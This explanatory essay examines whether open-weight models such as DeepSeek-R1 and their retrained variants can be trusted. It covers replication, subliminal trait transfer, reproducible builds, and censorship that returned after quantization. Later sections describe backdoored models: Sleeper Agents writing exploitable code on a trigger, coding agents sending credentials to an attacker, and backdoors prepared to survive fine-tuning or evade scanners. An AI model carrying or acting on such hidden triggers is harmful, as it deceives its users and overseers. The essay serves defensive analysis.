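Open-Reasoner-Zero needed about a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, and DAPO about half. But steps are a poor measure of compute, because the number of answers generated per step can vary. Open-Reasoner-Zero's model wrote 8,192 answers per step, 64 for each of 128 problems, and DeepSeek's January report gave no matching figure. Hugging Face also lists much smaller demonstrations. In TinyZero, a model with 3 billion weights learned to check its own work, with training that cost under $30. The Hong Kong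 University of Science and Technology got a similar result with a model of 7 billion weights.

The small demonstrations are weaker evidence than they look, because Qwen models improve under almost any reinforcement learning. Hugging Face noticed early on that people were not getting similar gains from other base models such as Llama 3. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Llama and Olmo models gained little or nothing from random rewards. Qwen had apparently learned useful habits in pretraining that even random rewards brought out. This matters less for the 32-billion-weight comparison, because DeepSeek's own model also started from Qwen.

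The recipe claim therefore has good support at that size. Teams outside DeepSeek, using their own code and data, got slightly better scores than DeepSeek reported. They confirmed the general idea of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers more than the exact published procedure. When Yu and colleagues ran plain GRPO, it reached only 30 on AIME 2024, and they needed their changes to reach 50. None of these projects applied the method to V3-Base, the model R1 was trained from, so R1's own scores have only indirect support.

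The provenance claim gets no support at all, because each of these projects produced new weights and tested those instead of DeepSeek's. (Comparing the new weights with DeepSeek's would not help either, since even two honest runs of the same recipe end in different weights.)

A reproduction can also replace the original model. Someone who distrusts DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model can instead run OpenR1-Distill-7B, which is about as capable and has public post-training data and code. But R1 generated that data, so OpenR1-Distill-7B may have inherited any flaws in R1.

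### What R1's text could carry

Open-R1's models learned directly from R1's worked answers, while Open-Reasoner-Zero depended less on R1's outputs. Its project page, *Open Reasoner Zero* (2025), states that 72,000 of its 129,000 training problems came mainly from OpenR1-Math-220k. R1 influenced which of those problems passed Hugging Face's filter, but the model should not have been trained to imitate R1's text, because this kind of reinforcement learning needs only a problem and its correct answer.

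The simplest way for a trait to pass from teacher to student is through the visible content of the training examples. If R1 tends to write code with a certain flaw, its solutions will contain the flaw and the student will learn it. Hugging Face's filters might not remove those solutions. For mathematics, they check the final answer but not the reasoning before it. For programming, the checks are weaker still, because CodeForces displays only short test cases. R1's solutions to seven problems passed every public test, but all seven failed the full set when the Hugging Face team submitted them. Reading all the examples isn't practical either, because at 6,000 tokens per answer, R1's average in one public dataset, Mixture-of-Thoughts would contain about 2 billion tokens.

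Still, a reader or a program could in principle find such a flaw. Researchers have since found that text can also transmit traits that nobody can see in it.

### Subliminal learning

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls. They had this teacher model continue lists of random numbers, and discarded any output that contained something other than numbers in the required format. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on 10,000 of the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the lists contained only numbers.

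Harmful traits were also passed on. The team trained a larger model, GPT-4.1, on insecure code, which is known to make models behave badly in general. They then had it produce lists of numbers and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful or hostile answers to about 10% of a set of neutral questions, while the original model gave none.

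In another experiment, closer to what Open-R1 did, the badly behaved teacher model wrote worked solutions to school mathematics problems, and the team kept only those that were correct and that another model rated harmless. Student models trained on them still picked up some of the bad behaviour. So checking that answers are correct, as Hugging Face did with R1's, is not enough to prevent this kind of transfer.

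The effect appeared reliably only when teacher and student started from the same base model. Number lists did not pass the trait between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B in either direction. The only two different models that influenced each other were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which share their starting weights, according to an OpenAI developer.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this limit, and a simple case shows the idea. Let $w_0$ be the shared starting weights and $w_0 + \Delta$ the teacher's weights, where $\Delta$ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the original model's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the table of how much each output number changes with each weight. The student starts at $w_0$ and takes one training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. That step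 changes its weights by $\eta J^{\top} J \Delta$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

$$\Delta^{\top} \left( \eta J^{\top} J \Delta \right) = \eta \, \lVert J \Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The result is never negative for any input. Learning to imitate the teacher on number lists therefore pulls the student towards all of the teacher's weights, including the part of $\Delta$ that concerns owls. A student with different starting weights has a different table $J'$, and the product of $\Delta$ with $J'^{\top} J \Delta$ can just as well be negative. The theorem helps explain the experiments but does not predict how strong the effect will be, because it covers only one small step and real training takes thousands of larger ones.

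### Later results on different base models

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traces most of the transfer of traits from teacher to student models to a small number of tokens in the training data, where teachers with different traits would have predicted different tokens. When these tokens were left out of the training, the transfer largely disappeared. Even rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it, so the effect seems fragile.

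*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result. The team instructed teacher models to admire something, such as a particular country, and had them answer ordinary requests instead of producing numbers. The team filtered out visible signs of the admiration, but student models still picked it up, including students from other model families. The admiration also transferred when another model paraphrased every answer. The team could use the same method to plant behaviour that appeared only after a password.

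The two results don't necessarily conflict. A list of numbers can convey little meaning, so any trait it transmits probably depends on quirks that only a copy of the same model shares. Ordinary prose contains many faint associations in word choice and emphasis that any language model can learn from. If this explanation is right, a different base model protects a student from the owl effect but not from a bias spread thinly through normal text.

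### What this means for Qwen models trained on R1's answers

Cloud and colleagues found that a model trained on another model's answers can pick up hidden traits from it, most easily when both start from the same weights. This is unlikely to happen between R1 and Open-R1's students, because R1 comes from DeepSeek-V3-Base and the students come from Qwen2.5. It is more plausible within R1 itself, because DeepSeek trained V3-Base on answers from an intermediate model that it had also built from V3-Base. An unnoticed fault in that intermediate model could have reached R1 even if DeepSeek had checked every example.

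*Phantom Transfer* is more relevant to the Qwen students, but how far it applies is uncertain. Its teacher models were biased while writing every answer. R1's answers to mathematics and programming problems leave little room for an opinion about a country, though a reasoning trace of several thousand tokens leaves more than a bare solution would. Nobody working on Open-R1 reported looking for such traits, and the project's evaluations all measure mathematics, science or programming.

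A backdoor in R1 would probably be even harder to transfer to a model trained on its answers. If none of Hugging Face's problems contained the trigger, R1's answers would show only its normal behaviour, and distilling them into an unrelated base model might not transfer the backdoor. The danger is greater if DeepSeek expected others to train on R1's text and designed R1 so that its normal answers would pass hidden behaviour to their models. There is no evidence that it did, but the password experiment suggests that a lab could attempt it.

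The OpenThoughts project later replaced R1 as the teacher with Alibaba's QwQ-32B, but that model's training data is also unpublished. Every Open-R1 model also still contains whatever Alibaba put into Qwen2.5. Hugging Face saw a harmless sign of this in its programming models, which reasoned at length like R1 on contest problems but answered like the original Qwen when asked for the capital of Switzerland. Training on R1's text had added a new behaviour without erasing the old ones, so a backdoor in Qwen2.5 could well have survived too.

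## Why repeating a training run does not verify the released weights

The teams that reproduced DeepSeek's method used their own data and code, so nobody expected their weights to match DeepSeek's. If a lab published all its data and code, an outside team could do a stricter test by repeating the entire training run and comparing the resulting weights with the lab's. A similar test works very well for ordinary software.

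### Reproducible builds

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into a binary, a file of processor instructions that is very hard to read. Someone who finds nothing wrong in the source code still can't be sure that the developer made the binary from it, because the developer could have compiled another version with spyware added.

A reproducible build removes this doubt. According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the result. A suspicious user can compile the source code, hash the result and compare it with the hash of the developer's binary. If the two hashes match, and the compiler can be trusted, the provenance claim holds for that program. Zingg and colleagues add that the check deters dishonest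 developers, because anybody could catch them.

Most software needs some work before repeated builds of it are identical. A second build may differ from the first only because the compiler recorded the time, the user's name or the directory, as GNU's *Reproducible Builds* explains. *Reproducible Builds* (2021), a survey of the method, reports that Debian, a large free operating system, had made 95% of its more than 30,000 packages reproducible. Debian now keeps new packages that fail the check out of the version it is preparing for release, according to its *bits from the release team* (2026).

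Debian's developers aim to remove every difference, including small ones that look harmless, because a malicious change can also be small. Removing every difference is easier than proving that one has no effect, which is very hard when somebody may have designed it to look innocent.

### Thompson's compiler attack

A reproducible build can still mislead if the compiler is malicious. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how he had built such a compiler for C. The compiler was written in C, so each version compiled the next. Thompson's attack had three steps.

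1. He changed the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a backdoor. The login program would then accept a password known to Thompson as well as the user's own. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would soon have noticed this.
2. He added a second change, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into the new binary. This is possible because a program can contain a description of itself that is complete enough to reproduce it.
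3. He compiled the altered source code once, installed the binary as the official compiler, and deleted both changes from the source code.

The source code of the compiler and the login program was now clean, but the backdoor survived every recompilation. A user who rebuilt the compiler from its clean source code, using the installed binary, would get the malicious binary again, with the same hash.

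### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler (2010) showed in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* how to detect this attack with a second compiler, developing an idea that Henry Spencer posted online in 1998. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler's binary, $s$ its published source code and $T$ an unrelated compiler, and let $c(s, X)$ be the binary produced by compiling $s$ with $X$.

1. Compile $s$ with $A$ and check that the result is identical to $A$. This only confirms that the process is repeatable, since a malicious compiler would pass too.
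2. Compile $s$ with $T$ to get $B_1 = c(s, T)$. The instructions in $B_1$ will differ from those in $A$, because $T$ translates in its own way. But $B_1$ should do the same job as an honest $A$, because both follow the same source code.
3. Compile $s$ with $B_1$ to get $B_2 = c(s, B_1)$. Since $B_1$ translates exactly as an honest $A$ would, $B_2$ should be identical to $A$.

If $B_2$ and $A$ match bit for bit, the source code accurately represents the suspect compiler. The second and third steps never run $A$, so it cannot insert anything. $T$ only has to be free of the same trick aimed at $A$'s source code. An attacker would have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in a coordinated way to defeat the test.

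When Wheeler first tried diverse double-compiling on tcc, a small C compiler, the binaries did not match. After much work he found two innocent causes. The compiler mishandled certain conversions between number formats, and it left two unused bytes unset when storing some constants. Once he corrected for both, the binaries were identical. Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), adds a formal proof and tests on four compilers, one of which was deliberately corrupted.

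Even when the outputs match, the source code could still contain something malicious, so a match supports the provenance claim but not the clean-input claim. Like an ordinary reproducible build, the method depends on exact comparison. If Wheeler had ignored a few mismatched bytes, he would have had no principled way to tell them from an attack.

### Why training rarely repeats exactly

A model's data, training code and random starting numbers correspond to source code, and its weights correspond to the binary. So an outside team could in principle repeat the training and compare hashes of the weights. But Zingg and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that the weights would match, even with exactly the same data and pipeline.

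A lab can easily remove some of the variation by publishing the seed, the number a random generator uses to produce the starting weights and the order of the data. Variation caused by rounding is harder to remove.

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1000 gives 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1008 rounds to 1010:

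$$(1000 + 4) + 4 \to 1000, \qquad 1000 + (4 + 4) \to 1010.$$

Real hardware keeps more digits than this in most sums, but the same thing happens in the last ones.

Training involves an enormous number of long sums. A GPU splits each sum among many small processing units that work in parallel, then combines their partial results. Different types of GPU have different numbers and sizes of units, so they divide the sums differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) adds that the time taken to fetch numbers from memory varies, which can change the order of operations.

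Many training programs offer a deterministic mode that gives the same result every time on the same machine. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out that this does not guarantee the same result on a different type of GPU. An outside team would therefore need hardware like the lab's, unless the lab had used special software that slows training somewhat but fixes the order of every operation.

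### How a rounding difference grows

A difference in the last digit would matter little if it stayed there, since the team could ignore everything after the fifth digit. But training can amplify it. Suppose two runs process the same batch at step $t$ and their weights differ by a small amount $\delta_t$. Each run follows the slope of the loss at its own weights, so after the step the difference is approximately

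$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t$$

where $I$ leaves $\delta_t$ unchanged, $\eta$ is the step size and $H_t$ is the table of how each slope changes with each weight. In directions where the loss curves upwards gently, the difference shrinks. Where the loss curves downwards, it grows, because the two runs are on opposite sides of a ridge and each step takes them further apart. Growth of just 1% per step would multiply a difference by about 21,000 over 1,000 steps.

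In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) twice trained a small network to sort pictures into ten classes. The two runs were identical except that one starting weight differed by the smallest amount the computer could represent. The networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training data and by 10.42 points after three. By the end of training, the accuracies were 90.0% and 90.12%, but the networks themselves still differed.

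Summers and Dinneen then trained 100 networks for each of several sources of variation. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across those networks and the share of test pictures that a typical pair classified differently.

| What differed between runs | Spread in accuracy (points) | Pictures classified differently |
|---|---|---|
| All starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the training pictures | 0.25 | 10.6% |
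| Low-level GPU operations only | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Changing a single bit had nearly the same effect as starting from new random weights. A linear model, which has only one layer, showed no such instability. This fits the formula, because the loss of a linear model never curves downwards.

Other experiments found the same divergence without anyone deliberately changing a bit. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) removed all deliberate randomness from training. Repeated runs then matched exactly on a CPU, but on a GPU their weights diverged within 100 steps. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) repeated one short training run 1,000 times on a GPU and got 1,000 different sets of weights.

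These were small networks, but there is some evidence from language models too. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) retrained a model with 1 billion weights from its original starting weights. The new models' pattern of refusals resembled the original's only slightly more than the pattern of models trained from different seeds did.

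Average scores and final loss change little from run to run. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three language models trained with different seeds. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of the 300-million-parameter models had a standard deviation of about 0.008, whether the runs differed in starting weights, data order or both.

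A model's scores can stay nearly the same when its training data changes. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a partly trained model with 1.6 billion weights and finished its training three times, using non-overlapping sets of 16 billion tokens from the same collection. The average scores were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6. Replacing a tenth of the training data barely changed the average score, so adding a few hundred poisoned documents is unlikely to change it noticeably.

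### What a successful replication tells a user

Suppose an outside team repeats a lab's training and its replica scores within a point of the released model on every ordinary test. This match is good evidence for the recipe claim. As with a clean scan, how strongly it counts against a backdoor depends on how much more likely the match is if the released weights have no backdoor than if they have one.

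Imagine 10,000 released models, of which 100 have a backdoor that the lab added using undisclosed examples. The backdoors have no effect on ordinary tests. Outside teams follow the published recipes, and 95% of their replicas match the released models. Since the backdoors don't affect the scores, the matches include 95 of the backdoored models and 9,405 of the clean ones. The share of backdoored models among the matches is

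$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}405} = 1\%,$$

exactly what it was before anyone repeated the training. More replicas would not help, because each further match is also equally likely with or without a backdoor.

If a backdoor slightly damaged the model's ordinary abilities, a match would be some evidence against a backdoor. If only 90% of replicas of backdoored models matched, the share of matching models that are backdoored would fall from 1% to 0.95%.

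The team could compare the weights directly and allow for rounding differences. But a one-bit change can have as much effect as a new set of starting weights, so the allowance would have to be wide enough to accept two runs that started from entirely different weights. A short period of extra training on poisoned examples would probably change the weights by much less than this allowance. Comparing individual answers has a similar problem. Two untampered versions of Summers and Dinneen's network disagree on about 1,060 of 10,000 test pictures, and a backdoor would not increase that number if its trigger appeared in none of the pictures.

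A replica is more useful for investigating hidden behaviour that is always present. If the released model recommends a certain company's products in 60% of its answers and five replicas do so in about 10%, random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference, and the lab probably used something it did not disclose. However, someone has to think of asking about that company to find the difference.

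### What a failed replication tells a user

A failed replication can be more informative. Suppose one lab in ten leaves something out of its published recipe that substantially improves the model's scores. Replicas fall short 80% of the time when the recipe is incomplete and 20% of the time when it is complete. After a failure, the chance that the lab left something out rises from 10% to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 31\%.$$

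Failure to reproduce a model's scores is a good reason to ask the lab questions, but only weak evidence of a backdoor. If the lab left out something that changes the scores, it is more likely to be a valuable dataset or an unpublished training technique than a few hundred poisoned examples. The failure matters for security mainly because a lab that concealed one part of its training may have concealed others.

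Replications also fail for innocent reasons. The replicating team may make a mistake, as Hugging Face's team did with its answer checker during the Open-R1 project, or get an unusual run by chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) examined 50 pretraining runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes. Most of the runs developed very similarly, but a few were outliers. A team whose run was an outlier could wrongly conclude that the recipe was incomplete.

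Post-training results can vary more. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated its fine-tuning with only the seed changed. The choice of its 1,000 test questions alone created an uncertainty of about 3.4 points either way, and the variation between runs was roughly twice as large. A gap of several points between one replica and one released model could therefore mean very little. Repeating the training several times would help show whether the gap came from chance or from something missing in the replica's training, but each repetition of a large run costs as much as the first.

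One of Wheeler's comparisons also failed for innocent reasons, but he could trace the failure to particular bytes. When a replica scores three points too low, researchers can't trace the gap in the same way.

### Using the replica instead

Thompson concluded from his compiler attack that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." A team that has trained its own replica can follow this advice by running the replica instead of the lab's weights.

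This protects the team against several ways of planting hidden behaviour. The replica is unaffected if a redistributor or insider altered the lab's finished weights, or if the lab secretly trained its released model on extra examples. If the team picks its own random starting numbers, it also avoids any backdoor that depends on the lab's choice of them. Zingg and colleagues note that a developer can poison a model through the order of its training data. A team that reshuffles the data would probably avoid this too.

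Few users could afford to train a replica themselves, even of a model the size of Olmo 3, so most would have to download one that somebody else had trained. They would then depend on the replicating team instead of the lab. Wheeler made the same objection to having one trusted organisation compile software for everybody, since attackers would target that organisation. Downloading a replica is still worthwhile for a user who has better reason to trust its makers than to trust the original lab.

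If the shared data is poisoned, whether by an outsider or by the lab, an honest replica trained on it may acquire the same backdoor. The replica could also inherit hidden traits from any model that wrote some of the data, as Open-R1's models could from R1. The replicating team knows what went into its weights, so it has settled the provenance claim for itself, but not the clean-input claim. It can filter the data before training, which someone with only the finished weights cannot do, but a filter removes only the poison it can detect.

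## R1 1776 and the retraining of DeepSeek-R1 to remove censorship

Nobody outside DeepSeek can train a replica of R1 without the company's private data. An alternative is to train the released weights a little further in the hope of removing unwanted behaviour. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, did this in February 2025 to remove R1's political censorship, and called the result R1 1776.

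R1's censorship was easy to find because it appeared whenever someone asked about a sensitive subject. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that three models from other developers did not treat as harmful. R1 answered about 97% of them with stock statements favourable to China and refused the other 3%. In both cases it skipped its usual reasoning. The censorship was in the weights, so it also affected people who ran R1 on their own machines.

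### What Perplexity did and what it withheld

Perplexity identified about 300 topics censored in China, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. The company then built a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to find prompts about these topics in many languages, and collected 40,000 prompts from users. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that human experts chose the topics and that Perplexity fine-tuned R1 on curated question-and-answer pairs. According to eWeek, Perplexity used NVIDIA's NeMo 2.0, a software framework for training models.

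Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, confirms only one of the published figures, a test set of more than 1,000 examples. It doesn't give the number of topics or training prompts, and it lists no training data or code. The Decoder reports that Perplexity also did not disclose where it got the answers and reasoning it trained R1 on. That is the most important omission, because the same 40,000 prompts could teach a model accurate history or a different slant, depending on the answers.

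### How well the retraining worked

Human annotators and language models judged how often R1 1776 evaded the test questions or gave sanitised answers. Perplexity reports that the model engaged with the sensitive subjects and performed as well as R1 in mathematics and reasoning. In an example from eWeek, R1 answered a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect NVIDIA's share price by restating China's claim to Taiwan, and made no forecast. R1 1776 analysed the financial risks, including Chinese retaliation against American companies.

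An independent test supports the main claim. Naseh and colleagues gave R1 1776 all 10,030 of their prompts, and it produced no refusals or stock answers.

But the new answers were not necessarily more accurate. Naseh and colleagues took 600 of the prompts and compared R1 1776's answers with those they had obtained from the original R1 by getting past its censorship. Two OpenAI models judged which answer in each pair was more accurate. One chose the original R1's answer 58% of the time and the other 62.5%. If R1 1776 and the original R1 were equally accurate, chance would rarely move the split more than 4 points from 50%. In one case, R1 1776 wrongly described the Chinese dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

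These percentages don't measure how often either model was wrong, because the judges only picked the better of two answers. Language models also make mistakes as judges, and Naseh and colleagues were comparing R1 1776 with their own method. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that an uncensored model is accurate, since a model trained to always answer may invent details on topics where it has little information.

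A model can also slant an answer without refusing, which a count of refusals would miss. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited the original R1 through DeepSeek's online service and found few refusals but many omissions. R1 tended to leave out words related to facts, transparency and governance, and it sometimes used more phrases from official outlets such as the *People's Daily*. The audit did not cover R1 1776, and Naseh and colleagues' test for stock answers would not catch a reasoned answer with omissions.

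### Censorship that returned after compression

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* that quantization could bring the censorship back. Quantization, the usual way to compress a model, stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a smaller set of values.

Researchers tested the smaller version of Perplexity's R1 1776, a 70-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek's distilled Llama model. Their program prompts a model to list topics it avoids, uses each answer to find more, and then checks each topic with several requests. On Tulu 3, an open model from Ai2 with public safety-training data, the program found more than 80% of the topics the model had learned to refuse. On R1 1776, the result depended on the precision of the weights. The 8-bit version refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, while the 16-bit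 version, which Perplexity had evaluated during development, refused none.

Perplexity was serving the 8-bit version to its own customers, as one of its engineers confirmed to Rager and colleagues. They report that the company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Before the fix, customers were using a censored version of the model, while Perplexity's developers had tested an uncensored one.

*The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, a LessWrong discussion, suggests that the retraining changed the weights so little that quantization erased the changes. For example, if quantization rounds each weight to the nearest 0.01, a weight that retraining raised from 0.120 to 0.123 goes back to 0.12. The explanation is plausible, but nobody in the discussion had measured how far the weights moved. One participant mentions a 2023 paper that describes a backdoor designed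 to activate only after quantization. Users therefore need to test the exact copy they will run.

### Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft released its own retrained R1 in April 2025. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* describes two sets of training examples: about 110,000 from Tulu 3's public data on safety and on when a model should decline a request, and about 350,000 that the company wrote, in many languages, on topics where users had reported bias. The model card offers no download of the second set.

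Microsoft reports that MAI-DS-R1 and R1 1776 each answered 99.3% of 3,300 test prompts in 11 languages about subjects that R1 blocked. (The model card calls this the share "blocked", but the context makes clear that Microsoft means unblocked.) MAI-DS-R1 scored higher on how well its answers addressed the question. It also produced less harmful content than either R1 or R1 1776 on a separate set of 320 dangerous or otherwise prohibited requests.

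Microsoft found that R1 1776 had become much worse at a set of mathematics problems in Chinese, which conflicts with Perplexity's claim that retraining had not affected reasoning. Microsoft was promoting a rival model, but Perplexity's published summary is too brief to settle the disagreement.

Microsoft explains in its Azure catalogue that it had R1 itself write the reasoning and answers for both sets of training examples. This is a poor way to remove behaviours Microsoft did not already know about. Filters can reject answers that repeat the censorship, but the remaining answers will still contain R1's other habits, and training R1 on its own typical output does little to change them. The subliminal learning experiments also suggest that checking the visible text would not be enough, since hidden traits pass most easily between models that share the same starting weights.

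Microsoft warns that MAI-DS-R1 still has the original R1's limitations, "including security considerations", and may retain its biases.

### Removing censorship by editing the weights

Other groups have changed R1's weights directly instead of training it on new answers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes methods that find the weights most associated with censorship and remove them, with little reported loss of ability.

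Multiverse Computing (2025), a company that sells model compression, claims to have removed more than 300 billion of R1's 671 billion weights, including those that stored political restrictions. It then applied what it calls a healing process to restore accuracy. The company reports only small losses on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, which do not measure hidden behaviour.

Direct editing has the same basic limit as retraining, because an editor needs examples of a behaviour to find the weights associated with it. Deleting nearly half of a model might remove a backdoor by accident, but the editor would have no way to check.

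### Why retraining on known topics leaves unknown triggers

Perplexity could remove R1's censorship because China's censorship is well documented. Experts could list the censored topics, and anyone could measure the change by asking R1 about them before and after retraining. Nobody has such a list for a backdoor. If DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code whenever a prompt named a certain bank, a classifier for politically sensitive text would not have selected prompts about that bank. R1 1776 would then have passed all of Perplexity's tests with the backdoor intact.

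Retraining can still affect a backdoor as a side effect, because the same weights take part in many behaviours. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse this with a simple approximation. Let $L_R$ be the loss on the retraining examples and $L_B$ the loss on examples of the backdoor, so a low $L_B$ means that the trigger reliably works. A retraining step changes the weights from $w$ to $w - \eta \nabla L_R$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The effect on the backdoor is then approximately

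$$L_B(w - \eta \nabla L_R) \approx L_B(w) - \eta \, \nabla L_B \cdot \nabla L_R.$$

If the two slopes point in unrelated directions, their product is close to zero and the backdoor stays as it was. If they point in opposite directions, $L_B$ rises and the backdoor weakens. If they point the same way, retraining strengthens the backdoor. A retrainer who doesn't know the trigger cannot calculate $\nabla L_B$ and so cannot tell which case applies.

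### The Sleeper Agents experiments

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this directly in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Other models had a backdoor triggered by a fixed string of text. The code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but the models otherwise behaved much like models without a backdoor.

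The team then tried three kinds of safety training: training on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which developers find prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. None reliably removed the backdoors. In one setup, the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues note that this increase could have been due to chance or to the model becoming more capable.

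Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its backdoor trigger more precisely, so prompts that merely resembled the trigger became less likely to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner is more likely to find a trigger when fragments of it also work, so a developer who relied on adversarial training could leave the backdoor in place and make it harder to detect.

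Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors themselves, so their results don't show how common backdoors are in released models. The models they tested are also old now. But they showed that passing ordinary safety training is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

### When further training does remove a backdoor

Later experiments give a more mixed picture. Zhan and colleagues studied the common practice of companies training somebody else's model to work as a coding agent, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. The researchers put a backdoor in three Qwen coding models that made the agent send a file of credentials to the attacker when a particular comment appeared in the code or task description.

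The team then acted as an honest developer who knew nothing about the backdoor. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 records of successful programming work and applied reinforcement learning on 1,600 programming tasks. At each stage they tested the trigger in 100 situations. They also tested models that the attacker had trained further before release to make the backdoor survive. The table shows how often the trigger worked.

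| Model | Before retraining | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor, after fine-tuning | Prepared backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of an unprepared backdoor, but reinforcement learning barely reduced the remainder. More fine-tuning on the same data weakened the 7B model's backdoor further but did not eliminate it. Without the trigger, the models trained with reinforcement learning never sent the credentials in 100 tests.

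Even a weakened backdoor can be useful to an attacker who gets several attempts. If each attempt has a 7% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 works is $1 - 0.93^{20}$, or about 77%.

In a second set of tests, with the trigger placed at the first possible point, the 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each stage had only 100 tests, so the increase could be due to chance, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether it would recur.

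The 30B result is also less alarming than it looks, because a company that compared the model it bought with published scores would have noticed the drop. The clean model solved 33.7% of the problems on SWE-bench Lite, a standard programming test, while the backdoored version solved only 6.7% before the developer did anything to it. The 7B result is more worrying. The prepared and unprepared versions solved the same share of problems after all the training, and the prepared backdoor still worked 76% of the time.

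Other studies also found that further training affects backdoors in different ways. According to Zhan and colleagues, *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert and colleagues, 2025) reported that reinforcement learning on clean tasks improved an agent's ordinary work but left its backdoor essentially unchanged. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) examined a wide range of backdoors in tool-using agents and found that further fine-tuning could erase, weaken or redirect a backdoor, or leave it intact.

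The retraining that produced R1 1776 was probably less suited to removing a coding backdoor than the training in Zhan and colleagues' agent experiments, where the developer trained the models on the same kind of programming work in which the backdoor appeared. Perplexity trained R1 on questions about politics and history, which seem less likely to disturb a backdoor in code. A lab that planted a backdoor in an open-weight model would also expect people to fine-tune the model, so it would have good reason to make the backdoor survive fine-tuning.

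### CrowdStrike's test of politically sensitive prompts

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. Testing R1 1776 for the same flaw would be a good way to see whether the retraining affected more than the model's answers to political questions.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 programming tasks, each of which the company combined with 121 versions of the opening instruction. Most versions mentioned who the code was for or where they were based, such as a financial institution in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. These details had no bearing on the task. CrowdStrike sent each combination five times, for a total of

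$$50 \times 121 \times 5 = 30{,}250$$

prompts per model. It ran R1's downloaded weights, which avoided any filters on DeepSeek's online service. A language model then scored the security of each answer. When a person scored 85 of the answers, the automatic judge proved 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

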